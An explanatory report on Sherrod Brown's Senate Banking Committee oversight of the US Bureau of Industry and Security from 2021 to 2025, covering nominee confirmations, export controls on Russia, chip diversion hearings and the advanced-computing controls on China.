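# Sherrod Brown's Senate Banking Committee oversight of the Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021–2025

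## The committee's authority over the Bureau and the confirmation of its leaders

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the agency within the US Department of Commerce that decides which sensitive goods, software and technology may leave the country, and who may receive them. Most of its work concerns dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, thermal cameras, encryption software and the advanced chips used to train AI models. It also controls some less sensitive military items, while the State Department handles the rest. Pelter (2021), then the Bureau's acting head, adds two smaller duties in *Jeremy Pelter Testimony*: BIS takes part in government reviews of foreign investment, and it can require companies in critical industries to answer surveys.

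From 2021 to January 2025, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat from Ohio, chaired the Senate committee that oversees the Bureau. His chairmanship ended because he lost his seat to the Republican Bernie Moreno in the November 2024 election (NPR, *Bernie Moreno clinches Ohio Senate seat in big win for Republicans*, 2024). On 3 November 2026, he beat Senator Jon Husted in a special election for the last two years of JD Vance's old term (Stevenson, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances*, 2026). Brown, now a senator-elect, expects to take the oath in mid-December at the earliest and otherwise on 3 January 2027, and hopes for a place on the Agriculture Committee (Brown, *Answering your questions*, 2026).

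### How the controls work

Most exports need no licence. Whether a shipment needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what. In *A Look at BIS*, McCaul (2021), then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that under 1% of exports to China needed a licence.

If an export requires a license, the exporter applies to BIS, which sends the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. A 1995 executive order gives them 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. If the departments disagree, a committee chaired by a Commerce official decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to more senior officials, then to cabinet secretaries and finally to the President.

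The outcome of an export application depends heavily on the presumption reviewers start with. In written answers to the committee as President Biden's nominee to run the Bureau, Estevez (2021) explained that all four departments reviewed every application to export to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. They considered items that could support only equipment below the 5G level case by case, and reviewed everything else under a presumption of denial.

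Huawei is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign companies, institutions and people to whom controlled exports need a licence. A listing alone leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover chips that a Taiwanese factory makes and sells to Huawei without an American exporter. The foreign direct product rule fills part of that gap by extending US controls to certain items made abroad. Estevez said that in August 2020 BIS widened the rule for Huawei to cover two kinds of foreign-made items: direct products of certain controlled technology or software, and products of equipment that itself came from certain US technology or software. The second category is broad because chip factories rely heavily on American tools.

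The Bureau has had permanent legal authority only since August 2018, when the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) became law. Before that, presidents used annual declarations to keep in force an older statute that Mike Crapo, then the committee's chairman, called "moribund" at a July 2019 hearing. The hearing's printed record is the Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020). ECRA also required the Bureau to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, which it has found very hard to do. Eric Hirschhorn, who ran BIS under President Obama, testified at the same hearing that nobody can write a rule about a new technology that is precise enough to be meaningful until people apply the technology in fairly specific ways. He said it may already be too late to control foundational technologies, because foreign firms sell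 them too, and Chinese customers whom the United States turns away will buy elsewhere.

### What the chair could do

The Senate's standing rules give the Banking Committee jurisdiction over export controls, along with deposit insurance and monetary policy. The committee also handles the law on foreign investment reviews, and Congress passed an overhaul of that law together with the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) in 2018. The two laws are related because a foreign company can obtain sensitive technology by buying the firm that makes it, which the investment law covers, or by buying the product, which ECRA covers. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee has jurisdiction over export controls.

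The chair of the Senate committee calls its hearings, but officials don't always attend. No one from the Trump administration appeared at a hearing in July 2019, and Senator Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat, said that senators of any party should not tolerate the absence. Brown, then the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that oversight ought to include the people who administer the law. The chair also decides when the committee votes on a nominee, and can write and advance legislation, which then needs the approval of both houses and the president. The chair does not control the Bureau's annual appropriation, which the Appropriations Committees write.

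As chair, Brown could request the confidential information that companies submitted in licence applications. Section 1761(h) of ECRA protects this information from public disclosure, but a committee with jurisdiction can obtain it if the request comes from its chair or its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania, the ranking Republican, could therefore request licensing files without Brown's consent, a right that other senators did not have.

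The full committee can publish the information only if it determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released about six months of licensing data on Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, BIS approved 113 licences for Huawei in that period, worth $61.4 billion, and much of the released data involved semiconductor technology. A licence's value is the most that a company may ship, and actual shipments can be far smaller. The total is still large for a blacklisted company, and the public learned of it only because the committee requested the data and voted to release it.

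### The hearing and the written questions

Biden nominated Alan Estevez as Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, the Bureau's top post, in July 2021. Estevez had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, rising to deputy head of its acquisition and logistics office, and then moved to Deloitte Consulting. Karen Freifeld of Reuters wrote that people had thought him a safe choice, partly because he had so little record on China. Thea Kendler, the nominee to oversee licensing as an assistant secretary, knew export controls much better. She prosecuted export-control cases at the Justice Department and had earlier spent ten years as a lawyer for the Bureau.

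The day before Estevez's confirmation hearing, McCaul urged the senators to get him to commit to clear timetables and "comprehensive transparency with Congress" on controls and licensing decisions (*McCaul on BIS Head Confirmation Hearing*).

The hearing on 21 September 2021 also considered two Treasury nominees. In *These Nominees Are Prepared to Protect U.S. Interests at Home and Abroad*, Brown (2021) devoted a few sentences to the Bureau's work and spoke longest about Graham Steele, a Treasury nominee who had been his aide. Brown did not mention China, but Toomey (2021) did in *Opening Statement*. Toomey told the two Commerce nominees that he expected them to make emerging and foundational technologies a priority, and he wanted controls that would not unduly harm American industry. He also used much of his time on the Bureau to complain about the steel and aluminium tariffs, which rest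 on its investigations of imports.

In July 2019, while in the Senate minority, Brown spoke at some length about China's industrial plans and its military use of commercial technology. He also accused the Trump administration of failing to keep security decisions about the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE separate from trade. But in 2021 he had to get his own party's nominees confirmed.

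The questions for the record, which members send to a witness in writing after a hearing, show the same contrast. Brown sent Estevez five. Three were about hiring and promoting people of colour and running an inclusive office. He sent Kendler only those three, word for word. The fourth was about the semiconductor shortage, which Brown said had hit Ohio's workers and companies particularly hard, and included a useful question about whether the administration needed more powers from Congress. The fifth asked for the status of a report required by the defence act for fiscal year 2021. (Brown cited section 9004, but the act's semiconductor provisions are numbered in the 9900s, so he probably meant section 9904, which orders a Commerce study of the chip industry.) Estevez promised to support the President's supply-chain task force, pointed to a recent BIS request for comments, and said he would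 find out about the report. He did not say whether the administration needed new powers.

Toomey sent Estevez 27 questions. He asked what would have to change for Huawei to come off the Entity List, and why, three years after ECRA, BIS had done nothing on foundational technologies except ask the public for comments. He also asked whether Estevez would send Congress classified summaries of control decisions every quarter, and requested a yes or no answer on whether he would comply fully with all of Toomey's requests for information.

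Toomey's list is much better as oversight of export controls, but it got him little. Estevez said he saw no reason, based on what he then knew, to remove Huawei from the Entity List. He said he could not judge the three lost years because he had not been at the Bureau. He did not answer yes or no on the quarterly summaries or the yes-or-no question, and instead promised to "work diligently to respond" to requests from Congress. When Toomey asked how he would treat requests from different members, he restated section 1761(h). He gave a simple "Yes" to only two questions, and in both Toomey was asking him to listen to industry.

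These answers are weak evidence of Estevez's own thinking. He acknowledged that staff from Commerce and other agencies had helped draft them, and the answers of Kendler (2021) repeat whole passages of his on diversity, section 1761(h) and emerging technologies. The exchange does establish the department's position, which was to give Congress what the statute required, through the two people the statute named. A nominee would not volunteer more, and the department did not offer the timetables and transparency McCaul sought.

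### Two holds

On 5 October 2021 the committee took up nine nominations together. Brown (2021) summarized the nominees' careers and said he strongly supported them all. The committee sent the nominations of Estevez and Kendler to the full Senate, though Robert Menendez of New Jersey, a Democrat on the committee, opposed Estevez. Matthew Axelrod, the nominee to run export enforcement, testified in October. The notice of the Senate Banking Committee's *Executive Session* (2021) listed a vote on his nomination for 3 November, along with votes on three nominees for the Export-Import Bank.

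The chair had much less influence after that. The Senate usually confirms officials of this rank by unanimous consent, a fast process that any senator can block by placing a hold, or notice of objection. The majority leader can still bring the nominee to a vote, but doing so uses scarce floor time.

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, placed a hold on Estevez in October. He was not on the committee that year, and Alper and Freifeld (2021), in *Senator Cotton delays vote on Biden's pick for powerful China job*, quoted his staff's explanation that he had not had a chance to question the nominee. His questions, which Bill Hagerty of Tennessee also signed, appear in full in the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Hagerty Demand that Estevez Confirm Chinese Communist Party Threat* (2021). They were more specific than anything in the committee's own record. The two senators wanted:

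- tighter restrictions on chip-design software and chipmaking tools for China, including extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process behind the most advanced chips
- a review of whether to extend the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule to every Chinese company on the Entity List with ties to the military or to human rights abuses
- faster work on the emerging and foundational technology lists, with regular briefings for their own offices
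- Estevez's view on listing Honor, the phone business that Huawei had sold off
- a review of the Bureau's security practices, including those it used during licensing decisions

Cotton lifted the hold in November. Freifeld reported that he did so after Estevez said he would "aggressively" police technology exports to China. At least publicly, Estevez gave little in response to eight detailed questions. But he had been avoiding statements on China policy, and a senator outside the committee got one from him by using a hold, which any senator can place.

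Menendez held out far longer over gun exports. In 2020 the Trump administration had moved export licensing for semiautomatic pistols, assault rifles and similar firearms from the State Department to Commerce, which also ended congressional review of those sales. Biden had promised as a candidate to reverse the change. Menendez had asked Estevez in writing whether the President had made a decision, and how many such weapons Commerce had cleared for export and to which countries. Estevez replied with a history of the rule change, without saying whether Biden had decided or giving any numbers. Menendez called these "non-answers". As chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, he had an institutional interest in restoring the reviews.

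The Senate confirmed the two assistant secretaries in the meantime. Jeffrey Snyder, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, records that Kendler took up her post on 20 December 2021 and Axelrod his on 28 December. Estevez was still waiting when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 7 March the Aerospace Industries Association (2022) wrote to the Senate's leaders that a confirmed head for BIS was "vital". Menendez gave way on 31 March, citing constructive talks with the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the Senate confirmed Estevez the same day, five weeks into the war. (The association put out a release on 4 April still calling for the vote.)

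The delay probably did less harm than the industry suggested in its letter. Freifeld noted that by the time of the vote, the Bureau's officials had helped assemble a coalition of 33 countries restricting exports to Russia. The episode better illustrates the limits of Brown's position. He had scheduled the hearing, moved the nomination and backed it in public, but a fellow Democrat on the committee then stopped it for months over a matter unrelated to China or Russia.

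### A full leadership, and how the next one fared

At an oversight hearing in July 2022, Brown said that the Bureau now had its first fully confirmed leadership since ECRA. This seems to be right. Mira Ricardel, whom the Senate had confirmed as under secretary in 2017, left for the White House in the spring of 2018, a few months before ECRA became law, and the Senate confirmed no successor until Estevez. Snyder's account might suggest otherwise, because it names two Trump appointees, Richard Ashooh and Jeffrey Kessler, as the previous holders of the two assistant secretary posts. Ashooh did hold the licensing post, until July 2020, but Kessler was assistant secretary for enforcement and compliance, a similarly titled job in Commerce's International Trade Administration, which deals with unfairly priced imports. Brown could fairly point to the gap in the top post, most of which fell under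 Trump, though the last fourteen months fell under Biden.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) welcomed Estevez after what it called his "unanimous confirmation". Senators' votes aren't recorded on the fast track, so the phrase means only that no senator was still objecting by 31 March. Kessler, President Trump's choice to succeed him, faced more opposition but was confirmed much faster after the committee advanced him. The committee, by then chaired by the Republican Tim Scott, did so on 6 March 2025, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banking Committee Advances Key Economic, Financial Regulator Nominees* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *Kessler Confirmed to Lead BIS* reports that the committee split on party lines and that the full Senate confirmed him a week later by 54 votes to 45. Estevez had waited almost six months between the committee's vote and his confirmation.

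The two votes are therefore a poor measure of how far the parties had moved apart on export controls. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat in 2025, asked Kessler in writing whether the United States had failed to use its controls aggressively enough on any technologies. Kessler answered yes, but added that controls should not be unnecessarily broad or "unduly burden American innovators". Toomey had made a similar point to Estevez and Kendler in 2021.

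## Export controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine

BIS had restricted some exports to Russia since the annexation of Crimea in 2014. It greatly expanded those controls on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion and five weeks before Estevez took charge. The new rules targeted Russia's defence, aerospace and maritime industries, and BIS also imposed controls on Belarus for helping with the invasion. American companies now needed a licence for many goods they had previously shipped without one.

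BIS also used the foreign direct product rule, which it had applied to Huawei in 2020. According to ICAS's trade and technology newsletter, *TnT Dispatch* (2022), BIS had never before applied the rule to a whole country. A factory outside the United States could need an American licence to sell chips to a Russian customer if it had made them with American software or equipment. BIS deliberately left some trade open, including medical supplies for ordinary Russians.

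Controls like these do little if other countries sell the same goods, so the administration pressed its allies to copy them. The coalition had 33 countries when the Senate confirmed Estevez, and by July he counted 37 besides the United States. Representative Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, later praised a coalition of 38 nations, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *House Panel Whips BIS Mule*. That may be the same group with the United States included. The count is a poor measure of the coalition's strength because 27 of the members belong to the European Union. The inclusion of Japan, South Korea and most of Europe's big manufacturers matters more, as does the absence of China, India and Turkey.

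### The July 2022 hearing

Estevez was the only witness at the committee's oversight hearing on 14 July 2022. Brown (2022), in *Export Controls Are Crucial to Weaken Russia*, told senators that BIS had issued 12 new rules since the invasion and stepped up its enforcement. He called the results "impressive" and cited one figure, a 60% drop in exports to Russia from countries that had imposed sanctions.

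Brown also quoted Axelrod, the Bureau's head of enforcement, who had described "the broadest expansion of multilateral export controls" since the 1949 founding of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The comparison is fair on breadth but overstates how closely the countries coordinated. CoCom's members worked from common lists, whereas Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions against Russia*, found that the countries sanctioning Russia banned substantially different sets of products, despite trying to coordinate. Brown encouraged Estevez's plans to strengthen or supplement the existing multilateral regimes, the standing groups in which governments agree on what to control, and warned that this would require patience from both BIS and Congress.

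Estevez (2022) reported that from the invasion to 1 July, the value of American exports to Russia in the newly controlled categories was 95.9% lower than in the same period of 2021, and that all American exports to Russia were down about 88%. Global exports of semiconductors to Russia had fallen by 74% between March and May. BIS had detained or seized 218 shipments worth $90 million. It had also published a list of more than 150 aircraft it believed had flown in violation of the controls, to warn anyone who might service them. Estevez expected the effects to grow as Russia failed to repair and replace its military hardware.

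The American export figures are probably the least informative of these. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), written for KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research group, covers 50 types of war-critical goods. Before the invasion, Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland sold Russia more of these goods than any other coalition countries, so a near-total halt in American shipments mattered less than what those four did.

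The hearing took place nearly five months into the war, but the senators seem to have been more interested in other subjects. SIFMA's *SBC Hearing on Oversight of the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2022), a trade association's summary, lists no questions about Russia, including how it was getting around the controls, though the summary is short and may leave things out. Brown and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada asked what more BIS needed to deal with China. Warren returned to gun exports, the issue that had held up the confirmation of Estevez, the head of BIS, and said Commerce had refused less than 0.5% of applications to export assault weapons. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, asked Estevez which proposals in Congress worried him, and Estevez named a proposal to make the departments' first discussion of a licence public.

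### Where the 60% came from

Brown gave no source for his figure, but Estevez attributed it to the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research group that had analysed 54 countries supplying about 90% of Russia's imports. The data covered roughly two months and ended on 30 April, according to motoring.co.za's *Exports to Russia from China plummet, study shows*. The data were therefore more than ten weeks old when Brown cited the figure.

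The 60% fall covers everything the sanctioning countries sold to Russia, whether or not it was controlled, so it can't isolate the effect of the controls. Exports to Russia from countries that had not imposed sanctions fell by 40% over the same weeks, which Estevez mentioned and Brown left out. That fall looked like good news in July 2022, and Martin Chorzempa, who co-wrote the study, thought China's weak exports through May suggested that Beijing was wary of helping Moscow. But a 40% fall without any controls suggests that much of the 60% fall had other causes too, such as companies pulling out and the turmoil in Russia's currency.

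Rerouting is a more serious problem for the figure. If a German firm sells bearings to a Turkish trader who resells them to Russia, customs officials record a German export to Turkey, so German exports to Russia appear to have fallen even though Russia still has the bearings.

Even so, the shock that spring was large. The countries that later imposed sanctions had supplied around half of Russia's imports in 2021, according to OSW's *A game of cat and mouse*. Combined with the two Peterson figures, that implies Russia's total imports fell by very roughly half. *Russian foreign trade after four months of war in Ukraine* (Simola 2022) also found a substantial decline between March and June, as Russia struggled to find other suppliers. The pressure was already easing by then. A month after the hearing, *The Squeeze on Russia Is Loosening* (Klein 2022) reported that exports to Russia from the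 major manufacturing economies had been rising rapidly since April, the month the Peterson data ended.

The 60% figure held up fairly well, at least for Europe. According to the ifo Institute's *EU Exports to Russia Down to 37 Percent of Prewar Level* (2024), the EU's direct exports to Russia were still down by 63% nearly two years into the war, although only 32% of EU products were under sanctions. But direct sales had become a poor measure of what Russia could buy.

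### The February 2023 hearing

The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on sanctions in September 2022, published as *Tightening the Screws on Russia* (2022). For a second hearing, on 28 February 2023, Brown invited three former officials to assess the first year of sanctions and export controls. Daleep Singh had helped design the Russia sanctions in Biden's White House, Clay Lowery had been an assistant secretary at the Treasury, and Kevin Wolf had run export licensing at BIS under Obama. The transcript is in the committee's *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls* (2024).

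Singh was the most positive. He called the effects of the export controls on Russia's arms industry "profound and underappreciated", and said Russia was running out of precision-guided munitions and night-vision goggles and was turning to dishwashers and breast pumps to keep equipment working. But he conceded that nobody would ever know the battlefield impact, because there was so little intelligence from inside Russia.

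Lowery was more measured. Early forecasts, including one from his own organization, had predicted that Russia's economy would shrink by 8% to 15% in 2022. It shrank by 2% to 3%, largely because the coalition had left most oil and gas exports alone. He still thought the measures were making it harder for Russia to obtain war materials. More generally, he said that countries adapt and "you cannot plug every leak".

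Brown then told Wolf that the committee had heard the "all-positive response" and asked him to "take the other side a little bit". Wolf complained that the allies had built their export control systems in the 1990s to stop the spread of weapons, and that most of them lack the legal authority to restrict ordinary commercial technology for broader strategic reasons. Every member of the multilateral regimes also has a veto, and Russia belongs to three of the four. Wolf wanted a new regime without Russia, as well as more data mining and joint investigation by the allies. It was a good question, and Wolf answered with a concrete version of the reform Brown had encouraged in July, but he didn't explain how parts were reaching Russian factories.

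Other senators pressed harder on whether the sanctions were working. Menendez cited a Bloomberg report that Turkish exporters had sent Russia about $800 million of goods between March and October 2022, including $80 million of electronics, and said that sanctions without enforcement "are meaningless". The witnesses' replies to him were mostly about oil. JD Vance, then Ohio's new Republican senator, asked how Russia could have a six-to-one advantage in artillery if the sanctions had degraded its industry. Singh replied that the sanctions' designers had targeted areas where the allies were strong and Russia was weak, such as capital and advanced technology. This came close to admitting that they had done less to restrict Russia's supply of shells.

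Brown asked Singh what lessons the Russian experience offered for China. Singh replied that China's economy is ten times larger than Russia's and that any campaign would have to start from a clear objective. Lowery expected allies to find it much harder to join a campaign against China. Hagerty complained that the administration had listed only six Chinese entities after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, and asked Wolf how BIS could stop the flow of technology. Wolf recommended using the Entity List aggressively and, more importantly, sharing intelligence to win over allies that make the same goods.

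Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, raised the restrictions on advanced chips that BIS had imposed on China the previous October. Wolf judged them "extraordinarily effective" so far, because BIS had restricted American exports, foreign products made with American technology and the activities of Americans together. He also thought they would be inherently difficult to enforce, since chips are small commercial items that foreign companies make outside the United States. Senators also spent a good deal of time on Chinese purchases of American farmland, and some on ransomware and a carbon tariff. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which represents domestic producers, therefore overstated the attention to chips when it reported that about half the debate concerned Russia and the rest concerned computer hardware for China.

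Brown sent Wolf and Singh no written follow-up questions. Tim Scott, by then the committee's senior Republican, asked Wolf in writing whether the controls were targeted enough to stop Russia and China from developing more advanced weapons. The committee printed the record in 2024 without answers from Wolf or Singh to any of the written questions they received.

### Western parts in Russian weapons

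The toughest questioning about Russia took place outside Brown's committee, in the Homeland Security Committee's investigations subcommittee, led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The subcommittee spent a year examining how American chips reached Russian weapons. On 10 September 2024, Blumenthal put executives from Analog Devices, AMD, Intel and Texas Instruments under oath (Rev transcript, *Homeland Security Committee Hearing On Us Tech And Russia*).

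Blumenthal opened with the Russian cruise missile that struck Kyiv's largest children's hospital that July, and said it could not have functioned without American technology. He had brought several pounds of Ukrainian documents listing components from captured weapons. By his account, American companies made 70% of the components, with over 16% from Analog Devices and over 15% from Texas Instruments. He accused the companies of "willful blindness" about sales through shell companies in countries like Turkey, Kazakhstan and Armenia.

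Those percentages are shares of the parts Ukrainians recovered, so they don't show how many chips Russia obtained after the controls began. Blumenthal said tracing showed that growing numbers of them dated from after the invasion. Tiffany Scurry, AMD's chief compliance officer, said the components her teams could trace were often old, sometimes decades old. Both may be right, since AMD accounted for only about 5% of the parts.

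Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, the subcommittee's senior Republican, disagreed with Blumenthal and blamed the administration's design of the sanctions rather than the companies. As far as he knew, the companies had obeyed the law, and buyers in third countries were importing the chips legally before passing them on. He put the diverted goods at about 2% of Analog Devices' 2023 revenue.

Michelle Stout of Analog Devices gave that argument some support, perhaps unintentionally. She explained that American controls don't apply to some simple chips if they never enter the United States and the foreign direct product rule doesn't cover them. American companies can legally sell such chips even to firms on the Entity List, and she said several do. Her company had told its distributors to stop, with one exception. One company's diligence can't close this gap in the rules, which BIS writes and Brown's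 committee oversees.

In a September report quoted in Kharon's *Senate Calls Out Semiconductor Industry for Weak Export Control Compliance*, Blumenthal's staff called the industry's efforts to improve "abjectly lacking". In December, they described BIS's enforcement as "a shadow of what it should be", according to BRG's *US Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee Issues Report* (2025). They also thought BIS had relied too heavily on chipmakers to comply voluntarily (Fortune, 2024). Blumenthal (2024) also asked Commerce to investigate Texas Instruments.

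Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who led a different Homeland Security subcommittee, took a gentler approach. At her hearing in April 2024, printed as the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Improving Export Controls Enforcement* (2025), she opened by welcoming the administration's updates to the controls and asking what Congress could do to help. Kevin Kurland of BIS told her that the Bureau had made a record number of end-use checks in the previous year, over 1,500. In these checks, officials verify who has the goods and what they are doing with them. He also cited a record number of criminal convictions and a $300 million penalty, which he called the largest standalone administrative penalty in the Bureau's history. That penalty concerned hard drives for Huawei, not Russia.

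Brown's manner was much closer to Hassan's than to Blumenthal's. He didn't call a chip company to either of his two hearings, and he treated the controls as a success that needed better international arrangements. He differed from Blumenthal partly because Brown's committee writes the law, while Blumenthal's subcommittee investigates. In February 2023 Brown could cite legislation that he and Toomey had led, including wider authority for BIS to limit exports to foreign militaries, intelligence services and security forces. His right to see licence applications would probably have helped little against smuggling, because people who smuggle chips through a third country don't apply for a licence to send them to Russia.

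Blumenthal's pressure led two companies to make modest promises, though only in the days before they had to testify. Analog Devices told him that it would examine all its distributors' export controls every year, and AMD committed to auditing its own compliance programme in 2025. Brown's hearings didn't produce any similar commitments.

### What Russia could still buy

By January 2024, Russia was getting most of the goods it needed for military production through intermediaries in third countries, according to the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions (2024). *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) confirms that the EU's direct shipments of embargoed goods fell sharply, while China, India, Turkey and some countries around the Caspian sold Russia more of the same kinds of goods.

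Researchers disagree about whether Russia's total imports of targeted goods fell. The French research centre CEPII (2025) found that the EU's share of these imports fell from 76% in 2021 to 17% in 2023, with China becoming the main supplier, and that Russia imported more of these products overall than before. Risinger and Hilgenstock, whose data run into 2025, found that imports of their 50 war-critical goods had fallen by more than half in value. Their narrower list probably explains much of the difference. It is also the better guide to Russia's arms industry, because the coalition chose those goods for their importance to weapons.

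Some of Risinger and Hilgenstock's findings fit poorly with Blumenthal's emphasis on Kazakhstan and Armenia. Apart from network equipment, they saw little sign that coalition countries had rerouted these goods on a large scale through members of Russia's customs union. Hong Kong looks more important for chips. It took over the coalition's former sales to Russia of processors and other integrated circuits, possibly by passing on chips that coalition companies had made. But even a flow too small to stand out in trade statistics can matter, because a missile needs few chips. Ukrainian authorities regularly find Western components in Russian weapons.

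Defenders of the controls reply that they raise Russia's costs and delay its supplies even when they leak. Stout made this case to Blumenthal, and the trade data give it partial support. The coalition's sales collapsed in 2022, while China's only took off in 2023, so Russia probably spent months short of parts at a time when its army badly needed them. (South Korea and Taiwan kept up meaningful exports until early 2023, which would have softened the blow.)

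The evidence on cost is more mixed. By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid for the same categories of goods, but it already paid extra in 2021, perhaps because it was buying better versions. Across all suppliers, Russia's markup over world prices stayed below 50% for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently. Ribakova (2025), an economist who testified to a congressional commission on China, argued that Russia could not get the battlefield technology it needs without China's help, and that this dependence creates new vulnerabilities. Computer-controlled machine tools, which factories use to make precise weapon parts, are the clearest example of this dependence. They are the only group of war-critical goods that Russia imports more of than before the controls, and it pays China roughly four times the going rate for them.

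## Technology controls on China

Brown's views on technology controls grew out of his views on trade. As a member of the House in 2000, he opposed the law that gave China permanent normal trade relations, and as chairman he still cited that vote. He argued that trade policy had let companies move production to China in search of lower wages, and that the technology and skills that moved with it had helped build up the Chinese military. He concluded that the government should restrict exports of sensitive technology and rebuild the industries that make it.

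### Brown's case for factories

At the July 2022 hearing on BIS, Brown moved on from Russia to American manufacturing. He noted that ECRA's own policy statements call for keeping American leadership in manufacturing as well as in science and engineering. He then urged Congress to pass the chip and innovation bill that the two houses were negotiating. When production moves abroad, he said, "the innovation moves with it", and 90% of chips now came from overseas. He put more than 10,000 Ohio jobs at stake, probably meaning Intel's planned chip factories near Columbus. Two weeks later Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States. (The Ohio jobs have been slow to arrive. In February 2025 Intel put back the first factory's opening to 2030 or 2031.)

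In May 2023, Brown said in *We Can Advance U.S. National Security* (Brown, 2023) that Ohio had lost over 276,000 manufacturing jobs since the NAFTA trade agreement with Canada and Mexico took effect in 1994 and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The figure is weak evidence of China's effect because it includes jobs lost before China joined and jobs lost for other reasons. Brown linked offshoring to security most fully in July 2024, when he said in *We Cannot Allow U.S. Innovations and Investments To Be Used Against Us* (Brown, 2024) that companies moving production overseas had "outsourced the technology and trade secrets along with it". He added that people in Washington underrated how much innovation workers do on the production floor.

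The argument only partly applies to chips. Most of the advanced chipmaking that American companies now depend on is in Taiwan and South Korea, not China. American companies also still lead in designing AI chips, even though Taiwanese factories make them, so innovation has not simply followed production. Brown's point about dependence was stronger, because so many factories are abroad that BIS has to apply the foreign direct product rule around the world and persuade allies to cooperate.

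Brown said very little about AI. He didn't mention it in any of these three opening statements, and when he talked about chips, he mainly discussed making them in America. In his July 2024 statement, he mentioned the chip controls in one sentence, noting that the administration had expanded them. BIS officials, rather than Brown, explained the reasoning behind the controls to the committee.

### The advanced computing controls

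BIS issued the first advanced computing controls on 7 October 2022. Kendler (2023), in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told the committee what they cover:

- advanced chips used for AI, and products containing them, including foreign-made chips that depend on certain American technology or tools
- chips and other items for Chinese supercomputers
- foreign-made items for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List for work on supercomputers or advanced chips
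- tools for high-end chip production, and any item at all for a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips
- parts that would help China build its own chipmaking equipment

Americans also need a licence to support advanced chip factories. For logic chips, which do the processing, BIS set the threshold at the 14-nanometre generation of manufacturing. Smaller numbers mean newer processes.

The original rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 for China, which matched the processing power of its restricted A100 but had a slower data link. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-link test and instead assessed chips on their total processing power and their processing power relative to size, which brought the A800 under control. The revision also covered more countries and required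 licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reported new restrictions on AI chips in November 2026.

Kendler tied these controls to the military uses of AI. Armed forces can use it to plan and make decisions faster, manage supplies, and improve radar, jamming and the interception of signals. Police can use it for mass surveillance by facial recognition. Export controls usually try to stop military sales while allowing civilian ones, but China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately blurs the two. Chinese companies also have little choice if the government demands their help. If BIS can't reliably tell civilian buyers from military ones, it has to restrict the chip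 for the whole country. *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* described this focus on strategic threats from particular countries as novel.

Kendler's evidence that the controls were working was weak. She said that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had removed 14-nanometre production from the services listed on its website, and that China's only maker of lithography machines had made no major advance beyond the much older 90-nanometre generation. Three months later, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. Her warning that China was pouring resources into its chip industry and looking for ways around the controls has proved more accurate.

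### The hearing of 31 May 2023

Kendler gave this account at a hearing called "Countering China", alongside Axelrod and two Treasury officials, Elizabeth Rosenberg and Paul Rosen. Fentanyl took up much of the hearing, according to Federal Financial Analytics' *Senate Banking Targets China's Crypto, Data Controls* (2023), and Brown and Scott had just introduced a fentanyl bill. Brown asked Rosen about American investment in China and asked Kendler what further investment BIS needed to deal with China. SIFMA's *Countering China* (2023) records only that she supported the President's budget proposal.

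Kendler's written testimony was more useful. She updated most of the figures in July 2024, and the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security, and the Defense Production Act* (2024) includes them.

| | May 2023 testimony | July 2024 testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese parties on the Entity List | nearly 700 | over 800 |
| Of these, added under Biden | over 200 | over 300 |
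| Licence applications for China reviewed in the previous year | 5,064 | about 4,494 |
| Share refused or returned without a decision | about 26% | about 30% |
| Average processing time, China | about 90 days | about 92 days |
| Average processing time, other countries | 43 days | about 31 days |

BIS was listing more Chinese companies and denying a slightly larger share of applications. Kendler presented the long processing times as a sign of care, but she also told the committee in 2024 that BIS was using computer systems from 2006 and 2008, which may have caused some of the delay.

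*Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (Axelrod, 2023) reports the clearest success, which was getting China to allow end-use checks after more than two years without any. In October 2022, Axelrod gave foreign governments 60 days to arrange a check. If they missed the deadline, BIS could put the unchecked company on its Unverified List, a warning list of buyers it can't vouch for, and after another 60 days on the Entity List. BIS completed over 90 checks in China in the next seven months. This shows that China responded to the threat, but not what the inspectors found.

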